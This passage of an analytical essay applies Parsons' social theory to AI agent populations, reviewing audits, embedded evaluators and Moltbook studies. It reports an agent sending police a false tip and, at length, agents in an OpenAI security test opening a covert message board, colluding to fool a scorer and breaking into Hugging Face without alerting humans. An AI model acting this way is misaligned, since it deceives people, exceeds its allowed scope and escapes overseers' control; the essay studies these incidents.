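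*p*(1 − *t*) / [*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

In this illustration, the prior probability that a mechanism exists (*p*) is 50 per cent, and the probability that documents show a trace of a mechanism that doesn't exist (*f*) is 5 per cent. If real mechanisms leave a trace 40 per cent of the time, the probability that a mechanism exists when the documents show no trace of it is 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 39 per cent. If they leave a trace 90 per cent of the time, it is 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 10 per cent.

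| Chance that a real mechanism leaves a trace | Probability it exists if the auditor finds nothing | Probability it exists if the auditor finds a trace |
|---|---|---|
| **40 per cent** | 39 per cent | 89 per cent |
| **90 per cent** | 10 per cent | 95 per cent |

With the lower figure, an auditor who began undecided remains close to undecided after finding nothing. Finding a trace is much more informative in both cases.

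The same calculation applies to the audit's total. If *t* is 40 per cent and *f* is 5 per cent, an ecosystem that has about 25 of the 64 items would produce 12 positive findings on average. If *t* is instead 90 per cent, an ecosystem with about ten items would produce the same number. Ruan's 19 per cent is therefore compatible with quite different ecosystems, and nobody has measured *t* for OpenClaw.

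Some mechanisms are also more likely than others to leave a public record. The designers of a payment protocol have to publish its specification so that people can use it, a court has to tell people where to bring a dispute, and a constitution has to be available to the people it binds. Finding no public record of these is fairly good evidence that they are missing. But training a model not to leak documents works just as well if the developer never publishes anything about it, so finding no record of such training is much weaker evidence that it didn't happen.

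This difference could produce some of the pattern that Ruan attributes to market incentives. Suppose adaptation and latency each have eight of their 16 items present, but those items leave traces 90 per cent of the time for adaptation and 40 per cent for latency. If the rate of misleading traces is the same for both, an auditor would find about 7.6 items for adaptation and 3.6 for latency. Latency would look less than half as well served as adaptation, even though both have the same number of items present.

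An auditor could estimate *t* by asking insiders to list the mechanisms they use and checking how many the public search had found. If the registry's maintainers named 20 and the search had found eight, *t* would be about 40 per cent for that registry. A second, independent search would take less work, but it would find only documents the first one missed. In Ruan's audit, both raters worked from the same survey of projects, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the survey was complete.

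### Recalculating the raters' agreement

Ruan reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the two raters. Kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how many times each of them says yes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most items are absent. Two raters who each answered "no" at random for three-quarters of the items would agree on 62.5 per cent of them on average.

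Ruan's appendix lists eight items that came to light through differences in the initial ratings. One of them, the infrastructure point for MoltDAO, ended as a yes. That leaves 11 items that both raters scored as present from the start and 45 that both scored as absent. If the eight disagreements split evenly, the ratings looked like this:

| | Rater B: present | Rater B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: present** | 11 | 4 |
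| **Rater A: absent** | 4 | 45 |

1. The raters agreed on 56 of 64 items, so observed agreement is 0.875.
2. Each said "present" 15 times and "absent" 49 times, so chance agreement is (15/64)² + (49/64)², or about 0.641.
3. Kappa is (0.875 − 0.641) / (1 − 0.641), or about 0.65.

An uneven split hardly changes the result. The list omits a ninth disagreement, over the OpenClaw Foundation, which comes up elsewhere in the appendix. Including it lowers kappa to about 0.62.

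For latency, Ruan reports agreement of 0.88, the highest of the four functions. The appendix lists one disagreement, over whether Moltbook users who challenge risky posts count as a working moral institution. Rater A therefore said "present" twice and rater B once. The raters agreed on 15 of 16 items (0.9375). Chance agreement is (2 × 1 + 14 × 15) / 256, or about 0.828, which makes kappa about 0.64.

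| Function | Listed disagreements | Kappa as reported | Kappa recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adaptation** | 3 | 0.84 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| **Goal attainment** | 2 (3 with the foundation) | 0.76 | about 0.60 (0.45) |
| **Integration** | 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| **Latency** | 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| **All** | 8 (9 with the foundation) | 0.82 | 0.65 (0.62) |

The right-hand column is a recalculation from the appendix's lists, not a result Ruan reports, and it assumes that the raters later changed only the items they had disagreed about. The appendix gives opposing scores for only three of the eight items and describes the other five as "debated", so a more charitable reading is that those five were never real disagreements. That would leave four disagreements, including the foundation, and raise the overall kappa to 0.81, close to the reported figure. But adaptation would then have no disagreements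 and a kappa of 1, not 0.84, and latency would still be at 0.64.

Ruan warns that kappa may be inflated because most items are absent. Such an imbalance usually lowers kappa, because it raises chance agreement, which the formula subtracts. Ruan recommends that future audits also report a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half. For latency, that version gives 0.875, which might explain the reported 0.88, but for all 64 items it gives 0.75 rather than the reported 0.82.

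An agreement of 0.65 is respectable for a new scoring scheme. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, which Ruan cites, agreement from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", the same word Ruan uses for 0.82. The 0.65 matters mainly because the disagreements are on items that determine how the results look.

### Which of the audit's findings survive

Ruan gives coverage as "at most" 19 per cent in the abstract but calls the same figure a lower-bound estimate in the main text. The figure falls between the strict and generous counts, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Ruan adds in a footnote that leaving out every borderline case would give nine to ten items, or 14 to 16 per cent, but the strict count already leaves them out and comes to 11 items.

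Ruan scores the legislation cell zero out of four in the text, as an example of strict scoring, but one out of four in the table, for MoltDAO. Ruan also writes that "hackathon-stage" mechanisms count as absent, which would exclude MoltDAO too. With a score of zero, the total would be 11.

The scoring of social networks affects latency more directly. Reddit and Discord receive no points under integration because they are social media and not governance infrastructure. Moltbook is also a social network, yet it accounts for latency's only point. Scoring all three platforms by the same rule would either remove that point or give integration another.

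These problems reflect a wider inconsistency, since Ruan applies the three criteria less strictly to infrastructure than to working mechanisms. Ruan counts Daydreams Taskmarket, where agents bid for jobs, towards an infrastructure point for entrepreneurship, but gives it no point as a working mechanism because matching buyers with sellers is an economic transaction, not governance. Holding infrastructure to that standard could remove up to six of its nine points.

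| Version of the count | Infrastructure | Working mechanism | Coordination | Normative grounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All criteria applied strictly to infrastructure** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Ruan's main count** | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| **Ruan's generous count** | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 19 |

Applying the criteria strictly to both columns eliminates the nine-to-three contrast between plentiful infrastructure and scarce governance. The contrast also nearly disappears in the generous count, where five of the seven added items are working mechanisms and the other two are the coordination items that Ruan's text overlooks.

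The finding that coordination and codified norms are scarce is better supported. Even in the generous count, only two of those 32 items are present, although the survey left out the model developers. Ruan treats a function as structurally underserved if it falls below 25 per cent. Latency does so in all of Ruan's counts, but in the generous count goal attainment reaches exactly 25 per cent and integration reaches 31.

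The missing court is probably the best supported of the individual gaps, because people have to be able to find a court to use it. The missing values are less certain, even though Ruan emphasizes them more. The audit does not establish that either function goes unperformed.

### Recording "no public information"

The AI Agent Index avoids one of these problems by separating missing information from missing practices. Its latest edition, the *2025 AI Agent Index*, covers 30 widely used products. According to its home page, the researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers, who could therefore correct entries or point out overlooked documents.

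The *2025 AI Agent Index* has eight safety fields for each of 30 agents, or 240 in all. It found no public information for 135 of those fields (56 per cent). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The index included only products that, as of 31 December 2025, had heavy public interest, a developer worth at least a billion dollars, or a developer prominent in the industry's safety efforts, so none of the 30 is an obscure project.

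A reader cannot tell from a blank field whether the developer ran no evaluation or ran one and did not publish the results. The index therefore gives no estimate of *t*, but it shows that nondisclosure is normal even among prominent companies. An auditor should therefore hesitate to infer much from a student in Porto not disclosing this information.

Ruan's audit could use the same distinction without new research. It would record the 24 items in the six empty cells as "no public evidence found" and keep "absent" for cases where the evidence shows that something is missing, such as the foundation's lack of a functioning office in March.

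Developers can ignore researchers' letters or answer selectively, and the researchers usually cannot check the answers. Readers also cannot learn from an index of products how those products interact. Even if all 30 developers completed every field, readers would not know whether two of their agents could settle a dispute over a refund.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The tip was written as if by a possible witness who had seen someone matching a description near the scene. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude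 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police then found the message in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), they criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip was submitted.

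Suppose an outside auditor had examined Anthropic on 1 September to find out whether the company's instructions stop agents under test from acting on real websites, and whether the company finds and corrects such actions when they happen. The incident would not have helped answer either question, because no public account of it existed. The message had been in the police website's records for six weeks, but it was presented as a tip from a person.

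In October it emerged that the instructions had a gap, but also that Anthropic had some means of discovering what had happened, though it worked slowly. According to Fortune, the company notified each government agency involved in the cases it had found, briefed the White House and began modifying its training to reduce such behaviour. Bot Mutiny adds that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. The earlier silence had concealed both a missing rule and a partly working correction mechanism, so scoring both as absent would have been right only about the rule.

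Even the October report contains only what the company detected and chose to disclose. Fortune describes another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website that Anthropic did not name.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for mechanisms that never appear in public documents. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues for using such evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that the way a company runs a model can matter as much for safety as what the model is like, for example whether monitoring covers every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm. Testing a finished model from outside will not reveal these practices. An auditor using Parsons' functions would want much the same information.

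The access such evaluators get varies a good deal. METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that, except where noted, it had left out no redacted information important to its conclusions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

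On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team had six members and used company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require redactions.

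METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research showed how much redactions matter. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

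A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. The letter declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, because the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers can learn what METR concluded, but they have to trust its judgement where the evidence is missing.

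Ajeya Cotra had objected to this kind of reliance in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that the field has no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Safety standards are hard to develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. The objection applies even more to Parsons' functions, since two trained raters with the same documents disagreed about what counts as a moral institution. If an embedded evaluator reported that latency was present but withheld the reasons, a reader would not know what the evaluator had counted as latency. A redacted finding on a narrower point, such as whether staff ever acted on a particular alarm, would be more useful.

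OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, however, get the complete version.

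Transluce will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A refusal does not reveal whether a mechanism exists, but readers then know to treat the item as unknown. Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it obtained a similar right to explain the limits of its work. This right soon proved useful when Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users. EconoTimes reported the complaint on 4 December in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

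| Source of error | Ruan's audit | AI Agent Index | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unpublished mechanism** | Cannot detect it | Developers can volunteer it | Can often find it, but may have to redact it |
| **Mechanism excluded by the criteria** | Likely, because informal arrangements do not count | Likely where an arrangement fits none of the fields | Less likely, if they can watch how staff solve problems |
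| **Published mechanism that nobody uses** | Requires a record of use, with exceptions | Hard to detect from developers' descriptions | Can check records and interview staff |
| **Overlooked document** | Both raters used the same survey | Developers can point to it | Staff can point to it |

Embedded evaluators reduce most of these errors within one company, but an open population has no single office where they could work. An evaluator at Anthropic could check whether training makes Claude keep documents private, but could not see the student in Porto replace Claude with another model. An evaluator at the registry could read its records of banned sellers, but not the records of a host that had shut down an agent for malware.

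In an open market, an auditor may learn more by becoming a customer than by reading public documents. At five cents a page, the auditor could buy 1,000 pages of translation from many sellers for 50 dollars, ask for refunds wherever the work contained real mistakes, and count how many disputes ended in a settlement and by what route. This test would detect working procedures even if they were informal or unpublished, and it would not count an appeals panel that never met. Finding out whether sellers keep documents private would take longer, because a buyer may never learn that a document has leaked.

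## What observers found in large agent populations

By 2026, two populations of agents were large enough for outsiders to check whether their members shared what Parsons called a normative order, a set of rules they treat as binding. The first consists of the OpenClaw agents that post and vote on Moltbook. The second formed in July during a security test at OpenAI, when agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages and used it to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

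### Roles and joint work on Moltbook

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for a division of labour among the 90,704 agents active on Moltbook between 28 January and 20 February 2026. They mapped who replied to whom and used an algorithm to group the agents by their position in the network. The algorithm put 93.5 per cent in a single group that did very little. A second classification, by behaviour, labelled 91 per cent generalists and 8.4 per cent "initiators", who mostly started discussions. Only 20 agents were classed as "curators", who filter posts by voting.

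These labels describe habits, but for Parsons a role also includes what other people expect of whoever holds it. The data contain no evidence that other agents expected an initiator to keep initiating.

Ruan uses a figure from the same study to judge how well agents cooperate. Yee and Koh searched 60,045 technical threads for joint work, which they defined as at least three agents, five comments and 30 minutes of activity, plus a technical keyword. They scored the 164 threads that qualified from 0 to 1 and set 0.5 as the threshold for success, which 11 threads (6.7 per cent) reached. The joint threads also scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than matched threads with a single agent, though Yee and Koh warn that agents may gather around harder problems.

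A thread scores 0.30 for containing code, 0.20 if the code is valid Python, 0.20 for tests, and up to 0.30 for the length and tone of its comments, so it counts as a success once someone posts valid Python. If three agents found the cause of a fault and explained it without code, their thread would apparently score no more than 0.30. The 6.7 per cent figure is therefore closer to the share of threads with usable code than to a measure of cooperation.

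Ruan, who cites an earlier version of the paper under the names Yee and Sharma, treats the figure as a cooperation rate and concludes that the ecosystem is "proto-social". In Ruan's scheme, a rate above 25 per cent would be enough to support reputations and governance, and one above 50 per cent would match human online communities. That comparison would require scoring human threads with the same formula, and many helpful answers on programming forums contain no Python.

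### Warnings against risky instructions

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for agents objecting to one another's conduct in a sample of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They called a post "action-inducing" if it contained any term from a list that included "use", "run", "should" and "how to", and 18.4 per cent of posts did. They also sorted the comments by keyword, counting those with phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement.

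Most comments fit none of Manik and Wang's categories. Agreement was more common than warning, and insults were rare. But warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts, which Manik and Wang interpret as selective social regulation.

The result is suggestive, but the word lists are crude. A post that says agents should never share passwords counts as action-inducing, and a reply that says "this isn't risky" could count as a warning. Posts about running software may also attract talk of risk because of their subject. The sample had 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts, so at least 85 per cent of the posts had no comment in it. Manik and Wang could not tell whether any agent followed an instruction or held back because of a warning. *Got a Secret?*, a study of privacy among agents, calls this enforcement inconsistent in its summary of the Moltbook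 research (*Got a Secret?*, 2026).

### Who was writing the posts?

Manik and Wang treat all the posts as the work of autonomous agents, but Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly under any agent's name.

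Li tried to use timing to separate what agents did on their own from what people prompted them to do. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts three times in quick succession and then goes quiet for half a day scores well above 1 and may have had a person prompting it.

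Li studied 9,838 agents with at least five posts over fourteen days and classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Li also traced six episodes that had made Moltbook famous, including a lobster-themed religion and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one was prompted by Moltbook's own design, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

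A security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours provided a test of the method, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9 per cent overall, which is hard to reconcile with the 54.8 per cent in the main classification, but the gap is large with either figure. It shows that irregular agents had attentive owners, though not that those owners wrote the posts.

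In another check, Li expected promotional language and similar signs of human involvement to go with irregular timing, but they did not. Li concludes that timing and content capture different kinds of influence, but one of the two measures may simply capture human influence poorly. Regular timing is also weak evidence of independence, because an owner can tell an agent to post the same opinion every four hours.

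The study still weakens claims that a culture arose on Moltbook by itself. It also describes a clear case of outside control. Four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of one another, produced 32 per cent of all comments until the company intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5 per cent. There is no sign that the other agents could have stopped them.

### Do the agents change one another?

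Parsons held that newcomers learn a group's standards from how others react to them. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested for this by representing the meaning of posts as numbers and tracking how each agent's posts changed during Moltbook's first weeks.

They first took each agent with at least ten posts and split its posts into an earlier and a later half. The later posts were no closer to the platform's average than the earlier ones. They then checked whether agents moved towards the kind of post that had won them votes, and found no more movement than when they shuffled the votes at random. Finally, they compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post, and found that the later ones were no closer to the post it had commented on. No agents kept a leading position for long. When the researchers asked on Moltbook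 who was influential, the replies conflicted and sometimes named accounts that did not exist.

Li, Li and Zhou attribute this inertia to the underlying model or the initial prompt. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) likewise traces most behaviour to SOUL.md, the file in which an owner describes an agent's personality. Some agents can edit that file themselves, which makes it harder to tell what the owner wanted from what the agent picked up. In contrast, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites findings that agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data and towards content that gets upvotes.

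These tests measure what agents write about, which a norm may barely affect. For example, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency every day could learn never to publish a password, and its posts would look almost the same.

In a longer study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found that communities can become distinct without individual agents adapting. They analysed 377,018 posts from 42 topical forums on Moltbook over the 100 days to 6 May 2026. Posts became significantly more alike over time in 12 forums and less alike in eight, and vocabularies grew further apart between forums. Yet agents that stayed for at least ten of the 18 weeks did not converge. Newcomers already resembled the forum they chose. Their average similarity to its typical post was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a forum picked at random. Agents that fitted in also stayed longer, though only by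 about two days on average.

This bears directly on latency, because a community of agents could maintain its standards through recruitment and departures without teaching anyone, as an orchestra does by auditioning players who are already good. Merton would have recognised this as a functional alternative to socialisation. But the Moltbook evidence concerns vocabulary, and part of it may be trivial, since someone posting in a cooking forum for the first time will probably write about cooking whether or not they share the members' values.

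The studies disagree about whether these agents could learn from the community. Li, Han and colleagues write that the agents do not appear to remember their own past, whereas Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature that sets Moltbook apart from earlier agent societies. An agent that retains nothing between visits can respond to a warning when it reads it but cannot apply the lesson in later discussions.

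### Four explanations for one warning

An agent that replies to a Moltbook post with "don't run this, it will expose your passwords" may be enforcing a norm it learned there, but the words could also have come from somewhere else.

| Source of the warning | What would have happened | What an observer would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| **A norm learned on Moltbook** | The agent saw others object to such posts and began to do so too | How it behaved before it joined, and what it remembers |
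| **Training** | Any agent with this model would object, on Moltbook or elsewhere | Which model it runs on |
| **A person's instruction** | The owner asked for warnings about unsafe code, or typed this one | The agent's prompt and the owner's messages |
| **The feed** | Moltbook put risky posts in front of the agent, or made warnings prominent | What the agent saw before it replied |

Observers of Moltbook have limited information about its agents. Yee and Koh note that their data do not record which model an agent uses. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see the prompts that set each agent's personality and interests. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can fully verify that an agent acted without a person stepping in.

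The effects of training and the feed are hard to separate, even in principle, when both push agents the same way. In Moltbook's first twelve days, upvotes were distributed far more unequally than posts. The Gini coefficient, which is 1 when one account has everything, was 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) offers two explanations. Models learn from human writing, in which people defer to popular accounts. Moltbook also displays vote counts and trending posts, which direct more attention to whatever is already popular. Either could make agents appear to "respect" high-status members.

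A researcher could test how much the Moltbook community adds to agents' warnings about risky posts by showing the same posts to fresh copies of those agents that have never visited the platform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents on Moltbook warn against eight risky posts in every 100. If the copies warned against seven, the community would have added very little, but if they warned against one, it would have added a lot. Manik and Wang's findings would fit either result, because they compared risky posts with other posts on the same platform.

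### A message board inside a security test

The July incident is far better documented. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was instructed to break into a target program using only one specified flaw, and OpenAI intended each to work in isolation. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through that flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

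OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July and later brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Three investigators spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how an agent with an impossible task discovered on 8 July that it could leave messages where other agents would find them, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

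The agents soon began working together to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. Hundreds of them spent the rest of the week trying to get past the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day.

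Some agents became managers. About ten hours after the board opened, its founder met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget of running time, and handed over its notes. The successor sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer.

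The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could own a task, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to change it, but the file vanished and the owner did not reply. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and went ahead after hearing none.

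### Why they joined

METR could also read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do. An AI analyst classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
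| **Solutions, or records of other attempts** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **Exploring whatever might turn up** | 44 |
| **An assignment from another agent** | 25 |
| **Resetting the target program** | 25 |
| **Helping peers or the collective** | 21 |

Most of these reasons are compatible with self-interest. Agents with impossible tasks all needed a way past the scorer, so each gained if any of them found one.

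Self-interest does not explain all of the agents' behaviour. They regularly passed on discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but help the others learn about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to honour their commitments. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own results, so they had little to lose. But at least one had a very large budget left, and other agents had to persuade it.

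Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. One wrote that hacking an outside company went beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused outright. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

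The agents still followed one human norm. An agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. A second agent, which had probably taken part in the break-in, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. Both agents held a polite email to ordinary human standards while hundreds of agents were inside another company's servers.

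### Learned on the board or brought to it?

Investigators could use the agents' chains of thought to separate some explanations that observers of Moltbook cannot. The first personal mailbox on the board appeared on 9 July, and no one used it. About five hours later another agent set one up. Its reasoning suggests that it thought it was inventing a new convention, although someone with only the messages would naturally conclude that the idea had spread. A later agent inspected an existing mailbox and explicitly decided to copy it, so in that case the convention had spread.

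The willingness to cooperate probably came from a disposition in the model. Earlier agents had used a similar board, which OpenAI erased on 6 July while investigating an outage, and new agents built another within two days of the restart. A culture passed down by older agents would have trouble surviving the loss of all its messages. OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May.

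Training is a plausible source of the behaviour. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, search their training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes.

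Instructions also played some part. No person told the agents to cooperate, but on the board they received requests from other agents and may have treated these as orders. The test also encouraged cooperation by giving so many of them a task they could not complete honestly.

### Which functions the agents performed

Parsons' four functions describe the board's activities quite well.

Its strongest function was goal attainment. The agents agreed on a collective aim, divided it into projects, assigned the work and recruited volunteers. Nothing comparable has been reported from Moltbook.

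For adaptation, the agents acquired and shared tools, internet access and other people's credentials, but OpenAI supplied the computers and running time. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that something outside the board ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and the remaining agents had not rebuilt the organisation by the next day, when the period METR studied ended.

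Integration was partial. The agents had owners, vetoes and precedents, and they apologised for false alarms. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages cryptographically, although at least one agent accepted a signature without checking it. Some agents ignored requests to hold off, and in METR's examples, other agents complained or reversed the damage rather than punishing anyone.

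Latency is harder to judge because the group lasted only days. The founder handed its notes to a successor, newcomers copied existing conventions, and agents that found the board after 13 July began signing their messages. The group's basic commitment to helping peers needed little maintenance because agents seem to have arrived with it.

A population of agents can perform at least part of every function and still do serious harm. These agents had common aims, effective leaders and some respect for one another's rules, and they used all of these to break the rules of the company running them and attack another company. Parsons' theory allows for this, since a criminal gang is also a social system. But it means that a high score on the checklist is not reliable evidence of good governance, because a veto procedure counts toward the score even when it helps an attack run smoothly.

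Ruan's cooperation rate would have missed the danger for a different reason. The board never found a general way past the scorer during the period METR studied, so its main project would have scored zero for success even though hundreds of agents were coordinating effectively.

### Why the two populations differed

| | Moltbook | The OpenAI test |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Many separate owners, with Moltbook controlling the accounts | One company, which launched and ran all the agents |
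| **Models** | A mixture that the data do not identify | About 95 per cent one internal model, the rest GPT-5.6 Sol |
| **Common aim** | None assigned | Each agent needed a passing score |
| **What investigators saw** | Public posts, comments and votes | Messages and about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning |
| **What they found** | Little sign that agents influenced one another | Assignments, vetoes and copied conventions within days |

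Running on similar models probably helped the agents at OpenAI cooperate. METR was struck by how readily they understood terse messages that should have made little sense out of context, and suggests that running on the same or similar models gave them much of that context. This similarity may also explain why so few agents refused, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

But these agents also had a common problem and ran long enough to work on it for days. A Moltbook agent typically woke every few hours, read some posts and left, and had no particular goal. The two populations differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most. Thousands of identical agents with no shared task might be as inert as those on Moltbook, and a mixture of models with a strong common interest might organise just as quickly.

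Having a single controller did not prevent the incident. OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning and shut them down, which no one could do for Moltbook as a whole. Yet Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its product safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the company had a working control but was not using it where these agents ran.

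The better records also have limits, because the transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. The investigators found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also caught it making other mistakes, and warned that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

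## Experiments on shared norms and enforcement among agents

Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, which observers of Moltbook and the OpenAI test could not do. Researchers can give every agent the same standard, put one agent in charge, or fine agents that break a rule. Most experiments so far concern integration, a few touch on latency, and none covers all four of Parsons' functions. But they do vary the factors at issue between Parsons and Dahrendorf, who disagreed about whether order comes from shared standards or from authority and sanctions.

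### Agreement that costs nothing

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group. In populations of 24 copies of the same model, all the agents soon settled on one letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

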